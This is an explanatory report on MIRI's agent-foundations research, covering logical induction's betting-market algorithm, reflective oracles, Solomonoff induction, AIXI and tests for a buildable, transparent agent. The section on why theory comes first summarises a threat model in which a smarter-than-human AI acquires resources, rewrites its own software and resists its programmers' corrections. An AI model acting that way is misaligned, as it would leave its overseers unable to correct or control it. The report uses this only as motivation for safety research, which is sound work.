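# Whether logical induction and reflective oracles could be components of a buildable agent

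## The plan to build AI from understood parts

Logical induction and reflective oracles are two results in the mathematical theory of reasoning. Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. A reflective oracle is an imaginary question-answering device that lets programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published reflective oracles in 2015 and logical induction in 2016. Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley co-authored the 2015 work.

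Logical induction and reflective oracles both came out of a research programme on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent designs". An agent here is any system that takes in information about the world and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The researchers wanted a complete and principled description of how such a system should reason and decide, so that engineers could one day build an advanced AI from parts whose behaviour they already understood. Engineers today mostly train large neural networks on data first and then study what the training produced.

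MIRI no longer runs the programme. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

### Why the theory had to come first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the argument for the programme in MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They begin with the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal, so a system much smarter than people would have a reason to acquire resources and to resist anyone who tried to change it. When an ordinary AI system misbehaves, its programmers shut it down and edit the code. A smarter-than-human system could acquire new hardware, alter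 its own software or create other agents to act for it, which might leave its programmers little ability to correct an early mistake.

They argue that testing alone would not catch such mistakes, because a capable search process finds solutions that its designers did not anticipate. Their example is a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. If the experimenters had simulated the board with only the features that seemed relevant, the algorithm could not have found this trick, and they would not have learned that it was possible. Test environments are always simplified in roughly this way.

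So Soares and Fallenstein also ask for a formal understanding of exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. They thought the problem could be studied right away, although work on a particular system has to wait until somebody has one.

Chess is their example of how this could go. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and replies backwards from the end of the game. The whole tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical chess program approximates, and without it, confidence in a shortcut would be hard to justify.

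Much of the case rests on this analogy, which implies that a theory may be valuable even if it is too idealised to implement directly. Soares and Fallenstein say such a theory would still supply the concepts for designing and judging practical methods. They concede that in many fields the application came before the theory, but argue that this order is too dangerous for AI.

MIRI looked for problems that would stay unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. This is a sensible way to find conceptual confusions. But because the researchers set computing limits aside at the start, the resulting theories give little indication of how much computation they would require.

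### Uncertainty about what one already knows

Probability theory is the standard account of reasoning under uncertainty, but it leaves out a kind of uncertainty that any real agent faces. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output, either because they don't know the input or because they haven't worked out what the program does with it. Standard probability theory doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what they know.

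The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see. This is *empirical* uncertainty, and thinking cannot remove it; the person has to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. The answer follows from things the person already knows, but they have not worked it out. This is *logical* uncertainty, which thinking longer does reduce.

Bayes' theorem handles the coin well but cannot handle the digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. In formal logic anything implies a true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation forces the probability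 of φ down to 0. In both cases, the reasoner cannot give the answer that any sensible person would give before doing the calculation, which is about 10%.

Probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*, and the mathematician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. The obvious repair is to require that B be at least as probable as A only once somebody has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed something similar in 1967, as did Christiano in 2014. But, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which was the original question.

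The usual defence of probability theory has the same problem. It says that if your probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that is certain to lose you money. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact that you don't can also do this to you. To be safe from every bookmaker, you would have to know every mathematical fact. Logical induction requires protection only against betting strategies that a program can compute efficiently.

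Soares and Fallenstein think almost all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty, even though the problem may look like a puzzle for mathematicians. An agent that considers the consequences of a plan, or the effect of running a piece of software, is usually working out what follows from information already in its memory, without enough time to be certain.

### What programs can and cannot settle

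Describing how much computation a question takes, and whether any amount is enough, requires a few terms from the theory of computation. A *Turing machine*, named after Alan Turing, is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. For anything a laptop can compute, there is a Turing machine that computes it, so "Turing machine" and "program" are interchangeable for most purposes here.

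A program runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of its input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes around n² small steps, or 400 for 20-digit numbers. Trying every n-digit combination on a lock is not polynomial, because it takes 10ⁿ steps, or 10²⁰ for 20 digits. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough formal stand-in for "efficient", though it also includes programs that need n¹⁰⁰ steps, which are too slow to be practical.

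Some questions are beyond every program, however long it runs, though not all of them are equally far out of reach:

- A quantity is *computable* if some program works it out and stops. The 87,653rd digit of pi is computable, and so is the 10¹⁰⁰th, though no physical computer will get there.
- A quantity is *limit-computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, possibly without anyone being able to tell when it has settled. Take the question whether a given program will ever stop. Guess "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, but while the program is still running nobody knows whether the "no" is final.
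- A quantity is *uncomputable* if no program works it out and stops. The halting problem, which asks of any given program whether it ever stops, is uncomputable even though it is limit-computable. Whether a program stops on *every* possible input is worse, because even the guesses need not settle.

Computable and limit-computable functions differ in what one knows about the approximation error. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes limit-computable functions as ones that a program can approximate to "arbitrary but unknown precision". Pi is computable, so one can ask for a thousand correct digits and get them. With a limit-computable quantity, one can stop the program at any moment and take its current guess, but without a margin of error.

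Some attractive proposals fail even this standard. Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed a probability distribution over logical sentences in 2013 with several properties that a reasoner should have. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no program can approximate it.

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that a Turing machine can consult to answer, in a single step, questions that no program could settle. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether any given ordinary program will stop. Nobody expects to build oracles, but theorists use them to measure how hard a problem is by asking which oracle would be enough to solve it.

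### Programs that predict each other

Programs cannot in general predict one another, even with unlimited computing power. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show this with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In the example, both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code.

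Suppose the first program is going to play heads. The second can predict this, so it plays tails. But the first can predict that too, so it plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the first plays tails also leads to a contradiction. In practice, if each program tries to predict the other by running the other's code, each ends up running a copy of the other running a copy of itself, and neither ever makes a move. The game theorist Ken Binmore observed that a machine can predict its opponent, but not while also taking part in the game.

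A halting oracle doesn't help, because it only answers questions about ordinary programs, and the opponent is now a program with its own halting oracle. The same problem arises without an opponent. If there were a general method for predicting programs, someone could write a program that uses it to predict its own output and returns the opposite.

Classical game theory avoids this problem by letting players randomise. In Matching Pennies, for example, the only stable outcome is for both players to toss a fair coin. But the theory treats players as a special kind of object that must be listed in the description of the game, although in the physical world they are no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. An AI that models its surroundings would have no such list, and would encounter people and other AI systems as parts of its environment.

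The same regress arises for beliefs. A player learning how others behave must start with beliefs about their strategies, which depend in turn on their beliefs about the player's own strategy. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked how every player could give some positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition they called a *grain of truth*. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the literature long consisted mostly of impossibility results and small special cases. Reflective oracles offer a way to meet the condition by answering some questions at random, with probabilities that keep the answers consistent.

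### The ideals that came before

MIRI's researchers could build on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction, and AIXI, a theory of ideal action. These were the two best earlier attempts at a complete theory of intelligence.

Ray Solomonoff proposed his theory in 1964. Imagine that some unknown program generates everything you observe, as a string of zeros and ones. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have done so and gives each a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so that a program ten bits longer counts about a thousand times less. In symbols, the weight of an observed string x is

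M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The chance that the next bit is a 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that continue with a 1. After 0101010101, the short program "keep printing 01" has most of the weight, so the prediction is 0. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the number of errors when the source of the data is computable. If a predictor that knows the source would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

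We can approximate the sum by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight when its output matches x. The total rises towards the correct value, but we can't know how much more weight will come from programs that have not printed anything yet. The predictions of Solomonoff induction are therefore limit-computable but not computable.

In 2000, Hutter added action to Solomonoff induction with an agent called AIXI. On each turn, AIXI outputs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. It weighs all the environments in a very large class much as Solomonoff induction weighs programs. It then searches a tree of possible moves, as in Shannon's chess design, but with the unknown environment's responses in place of an opponent's moves. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

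AIXI is harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter proved that its standard form is not limit-computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and such ties are hard to detect. Another is that the original definition of value assumes that the interaction never ends. With a slightly different definition of value, an agent whose choices are within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the least one can ask, since an ideal that no ordinary program can approach would be useless for guiding practical research.

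Both ideals leave out the agent's place in the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is computing him. Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its way of choosing. A real AI runs on chips in the world it models, and that world can damage or alter them. Soares and Fallenstein list as an open problem how to define learning for such an agent, because the only possible worlds are the ones that contain it.

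Another problem is that Solomonoff induction and AIXI are uncomputable, while the worlds they consider are all Turing machines, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) observe in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. AIXI therefore cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI, whereas real agents often face others as capable as themselves. Both ideals also ignore the computation that reasoning requires. They have every program's output immediately, so they never face an ordinary reasoner's uncertainty about a digit of pi it has not computed.

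Reflective oracles address the mismatch in computing power between an agent and its environment, and logical induction addresses the assumption that thinking takes no time or computation. In each case, researchers proved that something with the desired properties exists. For logical induction they also gave a computable algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". These proofs don't yet supply components that can be built into an agent. Shannon's complete game tree for chess wasn't a usable component either, but it led to working chess programs. The question is whether these two results have led, or could lead, to anything comparable.

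## What would count as progress towards a buildable, transparent agent

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) described perfect play, calculated that it would take an impractical amount of computation, and designed a method that needed less. MIRI's researchers took his paper as their model, so it is a good example of what turning an ideal into a working part involves.

### From perfect chess to playable chess

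Shannon started from a result in game theory. Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The result does not tell anyone which class a given position belongs to. To find out, a machine would have to search the whole tree of moves and replies. The fifty-move rule makes this search finite. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Shannon reckoned that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years for its first move. (He was being generous: the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶.)

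Shannon reduces the computation by stopping the search after a few moves. The machine then estimates how good the position is by counting material, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and makes small corrections for things like weak pawns. It works backwards from these scores, assuming that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. In his small example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies to them lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

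Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes a move at one evaluation per microsecond. Shannon expected a program that did this to play badly, so he proposed one that ignores pointless lines and counts material only in quiet positions, where no exchange is under way. He thought it would play a fairly strong game at human speed.

The practical design uses the same tree, alternation between the two players and backward reasoning as the ideal one. It differs only in replacing the exact verdict of win, draw or loss with an estimated score.

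### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power first

Nate Soares turned this example into a general method in a July 2015 essay for MIRI. He argued that if you can't say how you would write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter, you probably aren't ready to design a practical version. He divided the open problems of AI into those that people could solve with enough computing power and those that nobody knows how to solve even then.

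Computer vision was among the solvable problems. If an indestructible box displayed a picture with questions about it and scored the answers, a version of AIXI with a limit on the size of its hypotheses would learn to answer very well, given enough computing power.

Soares's example of a problem that nobody could solve even inefficiently was a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. No box gives this machine a score, so it has to predict what the world would look like after each plan and work out how much diamond it would contain. But each hypothesis in the brute-force method is a program, and the method can read only the sensory data that the program predicts. It has no way to look inside the program and find the carbon atoms. Soares wanted a way to model the world that would let the machine look inside its own model and keep track of diamond even after it discovered that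 atoms are made of smaller things.

Soares did not expect anyone to run the resulting algorithms, just as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, never computed the full game tree. He expected the benefit to come from the concepts, as it had with Turing and Church's theory of computation, which came before working computers, and with Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability. He listed "how would one ideally handle logical uncertainty?" as the same kind of question as Kolmogorov's. Logical induction, published in 2016, is an answer to it.

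### What the argument establishes

Any program that runs on a laptop would also run on a computer the size of Jupiter, so someone who has no idea how to write the Jupiter program can't write the laptop program either. Knowing how to write the Jupiter program doesn't guarantee being able to write the laptop program. The essay *Unbounded analysis*, which sets out the same method, describes someone who can't write even the Jupiter program as "in some sense confused" about the work the program has to do.

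But having the Jupiter program does not mean that the laptop program is close, or that one exists. *Unbounded analysis* acknowledges that Deep Blue's victory came 47 years after Shannon's paper, and that chess programmers needed new ideas in between. One was alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the tree that cannot affect the choice of move.

People can build systems they don't understand, because a training process may find a program that nobody could have written. Soares accepted this. He thought neural-network researchers could have got quite far without any formal understanding of probability, but would have struggled to say when and why their systems fail. His method is therefore better understood as an argument about reliability than about what it takes to build a capable system.

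Chess was also an unusually favourable case because its game tree, though enormous, is finite. MIRI's researchers also studied ideals that no program could compute, even on a Jupiter-sized computer. *Unbounded analysis* uses one term for both cases, which blurs an important difference.

Chess programmers could also test their shortcuts easily. Shannon's piece values came with no guarantee, but a programmer could play a few hundred games with them, and losing did no harm. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory because they thought such testing would not be enough for a system smarter than people. So an approximation supported only by a good test record, like that of chess programs, would not meet MIRI's own standard.

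Some readers of Soares's essay thought that the method could point research in the wrong direction. Jacob Cannell compared AI to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge a new technique by trying it. The practical way to simulate an infinite universe is to use an algorithm whose computing requirements do not depend on the universe's size, as some video games do, and thinking about vast amounts of computing power would not help you find such an algorithm.

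Kaj Sotala applied a similar objection to the diamond machine. The puzzle about what happens to "diamond" when the machine revises its physics assumes that the machine replaces one complete model of the world with another. A system with limited resources would never have a single complete model. It would switch between rough and detailed models and would need to keep them matched up, a problem Sotala thought ordinary machine-learning research was well placed to solve.

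Soares replied that spare computing power can't make a problem harder, because you can always leave it unused. He also pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their programmers could have concluded that messy rules were the best anyone could do, before Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, a principled way to represent which uncertain quantities depend on which. Cannell answered that these models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that trained neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere. If he was right, most engineers didn't adopt the sound theory when it became available, and later switched to systems that are even harder to interpret.

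The method can also go wrong when researchers remove the difficulty along with the computing limits. MIRI studied how an AI could trust a smarter successor that it had designed. *Unbounded analysis* describes an easy answer, in which the AI simulates the successor exactly and checks what it does. But the AI must then be larger than its successor, so this answer excludes the smarter successors that made the problem interesting. Another mistake is to add a term for "all the effects of the agent's actions on its own hardware" to a formula without saying how to calculate that term. Nobody could then write the program, even for a Jupiter-sized computer.

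### Understood methods with opaque contents

Even a correct and computationally practical theory might leave an agent opaque. Jessica Taylor, who worked on these problems at MIRI, explained how by distinguishing two levels of reasoning. *Top-level reasoning* is what a system does by methods that its designers understand. *Subsystem reasoning* is reasoning that those methods produce but that the designers do not, by default, understand as an algorithm.

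Her examples included AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its designers understood its top-level reasoning, which consisted of the tree search and the training. The search explores the more promising moves in greater depth. In training, the program played against itself, and a standard procedure adjusted its neural networks in response to the results. But one of the networks suggests moves, and it may do so by predicting their consequences in some way that nobody wrote down, which would be subsystem reasoning.

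If someone replaced AlphaGo's search with one that provably makes the best use of the network's suggestions, the network would be as opaque as before. Solomonoff induction is a more extreme case, because its top-level reasoning is a one-line rule for weighing programs. The predictions come from the programs that survive, and the rule gives no information about how those programs work. Taylor thought that, with enough computing power, some of them would be sophisticated reasoners with their own aims.

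She said MIRI's main worry was that, on the usual path of AI development, good planning would appear in the subsystems, together with a more or less random goal. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and put it at the top level, where designers could see it. The designers would still have to give it the right goal.

Taylor was unsure that this required a new theory. She thought AlphaGo's overall performance could mostly be explained from its top level, and she observed that its search already handles a small piece of logical uncertainty. The rules of Go determine the result of perfect play, but the program lacks the time to compute it, so it estimates. Its designers achieved this without a general theory, and researchers might learn to handle larger pieces in the same informal way.

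### Clearer concepts, or a theory to build from

How much an opaque part matters depends on the programme's aim, and its supporters did not all name the same one. Rice and Manheim collected the arguments for the programme in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022). They found that supporters sometimes used several arguments at once, or left it unclear which one they meant. Two of the aims they identified matter most here.

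One aim is to become less confused about notions such as agency and logical uncertainty, which MIRI called *deconfusion*. It doesn't require an algorithm or even a finished theory. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky's expectation that the techniques people could adapt for a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that the complicated aspects of the research would not carry over. To succeed, the programme would have had to produce concepts that people building or checking AI systems use to predict, explain or fix a fault. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an imprecise theory could help even in this way, because too many steps lie between the theory and a finished AI system. Issa Rice had described those steps in his 2020 post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (HRAD stands for highly reliable agent design). The theory has to inform machine learning, and machine learning has to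 produce the advanced AI.

The other aim is a theory precise enough to build an agent from, which Rice and Manheim call *precise specification*. They call a theory precise if it can support further layers built on top of it. In their example, economics would have a precise theory if every step worked in deriving inflation and recessions from the preferences of individual buyers and sellers. For AI, this would mean a specification of the agent, and methods of implementing it that leave the operators with a good idea of how the system reasons internally. Abram Demski of MIRI said he expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point. Shah doubts that such a theory exists, and Paul Christiano suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy questioned whether the theory would be useful in practice even if someone found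 it.

A still more ambitious aim would be a theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including one whose makers don't understand it. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between this and a theory for building agents to the difference between "for all" and "there exists" in logic, since a theory for building agents needs only one kind of agent that its designers understand. They found no MIRI researcher who claimed to be aiming for the predictive theory, though the independent researcher John Wentworth was.

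People can easily slide between the first two aims. A supporter may defend logical induction as a clarification when asked what it runs on, and as a foundation for building AI when asked why it deserves priority. A fair assessment considers each aim separately.

### Six tests for a component

The six tests below are this report's own arrangement, not a standard that MIRI or its critics adopted. A result could fail most of them and still clarify a concept, but it must pass all six to be usable in a transparent agent.

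**Existence.** Someone has proved that a thing with the desired properties exists. Shannon's example is a version of chess in which players may pass. White can always force at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move. The proof is complete even though it doesn't identify any good moves.

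An AI that relied on formal logic would find it useful, when designing a successor, to infer "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound." But, as Soares and Fallenstein explain, a result from the 1930s by Gödel, Kleene and Rosser shows that such reasoning leads to contradictions, so no consistent logical system of the usual kind can allow it.

A method is **computable** if some program can calculate its output to a known accuracy. Shannon's complete search of the chess tree meets this standard, although it would take too long to finish in practice. Solomonoff induction does not, because its running totals approach the right values but there is no way to compute how close they are.

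One test is whether someone has stated a limit on the agent's running time in advance. Shannon's three-move search passes, with its billion evaluations and a memory of about 3,000 bits. An agent that searches for a proof until it finds one, with no limit on the proof's length, fails.

This test is easy to pass because the stated limit can be absurdly large. The explanatory website Arbital describes AIXI-tl, a time-limited version of AIXI that would still need an impossibly large computer. Anyone applying the test also has to compare the limit with existing machines.

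An approximation would count as progress if it needed less computation and kept a stated guarantee. In chess, alpha-beta pruning gives the best move the same value as a full search to the same depth, usually after examining far fewer positions. Shannon's piece count has no such guarantee. Halfway through an exchange of queens, it puts White nine points ahead, just before Black recaptures. Counting only in quiet positions fixes this error, but Shannon had no way to say how often the improved program would misjudge a position.

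A reply to Rice's post explains that the guarantee matters because every simplification loses something, and a precise theory lets people work out how much. If nobody can do that for the simplified version, the theorems about the ideal version provide no assurance about the program that runs.

A component fits into an agent if designers can give it a question they choose and use the answer to select an action. The chess search meets this criterion because it accepts any position and returns a move.

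An agent could have flawless forecasts and still lack what it needs to decide. Consider the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself, and a predictor correctly forecasts that both will defect. To choose well, the program needs to know what would happen if it cooperated, even though it won't. Soares and Fallenstein point out that standard causal reasoning gets this wrong. It changes the program's move but not the copy's, and so recommends defecting, although the two moves are bound to be the same. They listed the correct way to reason about such cases as an open problem.

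In a transparent system, designers can tell from the design what the system is reasoning about. Shannon's program represents the board as 64 numbers between −6 and 6, where 1 is a white pawn and −6 is the black king. Each term in its scoring formula stands for something a chess player would recognise. If the machine gives up a knight, the programmer can follow the line of play and see which term made the sacrifice look worthwhile.

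AlphaGo's move-suggesting network fails this test, and so do the opaque programs that Soares's diamond machine would have to search for representations of carbon atoms. Publishing the algorithm isn't enough to pass. The formula for Solomonoff induction is public, but it only shows how the hypotheses get their weights, not what any of them represents.

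## How logical induction works and what it guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an explicit algorithm for logical induction and proved that it works, so logical inductors exist and are computable. The algorithm revises its probabilities each day, and all its main properties follow from one requirement about betting.

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probability for each sentence in a formal language as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a conjecture a probability of 75% has to buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents, so anyone with good grounds for a different probability can expect to make money. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no efficient program can make unlimited money from the reasoner while risking only a limited amount.

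### The logical induction criterion

A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. A *deductive process* is a slow program that runs alongside the market and proves more and more sentences. D_n is the set of sentences it has proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices predict what the deductive process will prove later.

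Shares in an unproved sentence have no settled value yet, so the definition considers every value they might have. A *world* labels each sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it labels everything in D_n true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". This test is lenient, because a plausible world can label both "this digit of pi is 7" and "this digit of pi is 8" true until the deductive process has produced sentences that rule this out. But a program can carry out the test, because the traders hold shares in only finitely many sentences on any day.

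A *trader* is a program that takes the day number n and produces orders, such as "buy three shares of φ and sell two of ψ". The number of shares can be a formula that depends on all the prices so far, including today's. The trader must produce its orders in time polynomial in n, so it can run for longer on later days.

Let T_i stand for everything the trader exchanges on day i, both shares and cash, and let W(T_i) be the value of that exchange in world W. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of numbers

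W(T_1) + W(T_2) + … + W(T_n), for every day n and every world W plausible on day n,

has a floor but no ceiling. The *logical induction criterion* says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Any market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without end, and the market is not a logical inductor.

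A trader can also exploit a market through sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Suppose φ is such a sentence, and φ costs 20 cents while "not φ" costs 30 cents. One share of each costs 50 cents, and in every plausible world exactly one of the two is worth $1. Each pair adds 50 cents to the value of the trader's holdings, although neither share ever pays out.

Limiting the traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit would give a logical inductor that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

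### Why orders must change gradually with the price

The algorithm sets prices based on what the traders would do, while the traders decide what to do based on the prices. This circular dependence may have no solution. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader might buy one share whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise, so no price would stop it from trading.

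The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to be continuous in the prices, so a tiny change in price produces only a tiny change in the order. A continuous version of the same trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 50 cents or more, and move steadily from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at 49.5 cents. In general, a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

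A trader's orders are formulas built from rational numbers and past and present prices. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by a number close to zero. Traders can still detect many kinds of mispricing, but only with limited precision, because a small enough change in price barely changes their orders.

### The four routines

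**Budgeter** limits how much a trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $10 and its past trades have lost $6 in some plausible world, leaving $4. If today's order would lose $8 there, Budgeter halves the order. It checks every plausible world and applies the largest cut that any of them requires. Once the trader's uncut orders would have lost the whole budget in some plausible world, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. A trader whose losses stay within the budget trades exactly as before.

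TradingFirm combines all polynomial-time traders into one. This requires a list of them, but there is no general way to tell from a program's code whether it runs in polynomial time. So the list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit. TradingFirm runs each program up to its limit, and if the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, that trader makes no trade that day. Trader k starts trading on day k, so only finitely many are active on any day.

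Nobody knows in advance how much a good trader will have to lose before it starts to win. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b), and the firm's total order is

Σ 2^(−k−b) × Budgeter(b, trader k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, … and b = 1, 2, 3, …

The program can calculate the infinite sum over budgets because, above a certain budget, the limit doesn't affect that day's order. The remaining copies all trade identically, so their weights add up to a simple number.

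The weights are small enough that all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any one trader exploits the market, some copy of that trader has a large enough budget to trade freely and gains without limit. The firm gets a fixed fraction of those gains, less at most $2 for the other copies' losses, so it exploits the market too.

**MarketMaker** takes the orders of a single trader and finds prices for the day at which that trader gains almost nothing. To see that such prices exist, consider a rule for adjusting a list of prices:

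new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader would buy, cut off at 0 and 1.

The rule raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged, called a *fixed point*. At a fixed point, the trader either places no order for φ, buys φ at the maximum price of $1, or sells it at the minimum price of $0. In each case it cannot profit, whether φ is true or false.

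Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't give its location, so MarketMaker searches by brute force. It goes through all possible lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. This takes an enormous amount of computation.

Each day, the full algorithm runs TradingFirm, which uses past prices to produce one combined order, and then MarketMaker, which sets the day's prices to limit the firm's gain from that order. These limits keep the firm's total gain over all time below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If a polynomial-time trader exploited the market, the firm's gains would have no limit, which is a contradiction. So no such trader exists, and the market is a logical inductor.

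The proof rules out unlimited profits, but it allows very large ones. By the same arithmetic, the copy of trader 20 with a budget of $10 could gain up to 3 × 2^30 dollars, or about $3.2 billion, before the firm's gain had to exceed $1.

### An example with two traders

Suppose that only two traders are active, that both trade in the same sentence, and that we can ignore budgets. If the price is p, trader 1 buys 10(0.6 − p) shares and trader 2 buys 5(0.2 − p), where a negative number means selling. Trader 1 acts as though the sentence were worth 60 cents, and trader 2 as though it were worth 20 cents. With budgets left out, their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The combined order is

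1/2 × 10(0.6 − p) + 1/4 × 5(0.2 − p) = 3.25 − 6.25p,

which is zero when p = 0.52.

At 52 cents, trader 1 buys 0.8 of a share and trader 2 sells 1.6. After weighting, the firm buys 0.4 and sells 0.4, so its trades cancel and it cannot gain whether the sentence is true or false. If the sentence is true, trader 1 still gains about 38 cents and trader 2 loses about 77.

MarketMaker only has to find a price close to 52 cents. On day 2 it can let the trader gain up to 25 cents, so any price from 45 to 58 cents would do. By day 10 the price has to be within about 0.03 cents of 52 cents.

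The budgets make the prices improve. If sentences of this kind keep turning out to be true, trader 2 keeps losing money, and Budgeter cuts its orders. If those orders fell to a tenth of their original size, the combined order would be zero at about 59 cents. Copies of trader 2 with larger budgets would last longer, but they have less weight. Trader 1 can stake its winnings as well as its original budget. Prices therefore move towards those favoured by traders that have been right so far, without the algorithm having to judge whether a trader's reasoning makes sense. Solomonoff induction similarly gives more weight to programs that have predicted well.

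### A sentence about its own price

The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" no longer causes trouble once the orders are continuous. MarketMaker finds a price at which the firm would gain almost nothing whether the sentence is true or false. Such a price always exists, and MarketMaker can find it without determining whether the sentence is true.

For each day n, let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents or lower on infinitely many days, χ_n is true on each of those days, so a trader can buy a share for at most 40 cents and later find that it is worth $1. By waiting until each share's value is proved before buying the next, the trader limits its risk while its profits grow without bound. If the price is 60 cents or higher on infinitely many days, χ_n is false on those days, and a trader can profit by selling. The same argument works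 for any fixed distance from 50 cents, so the price of χ_n on day n must converge to 50 cents as n grows.

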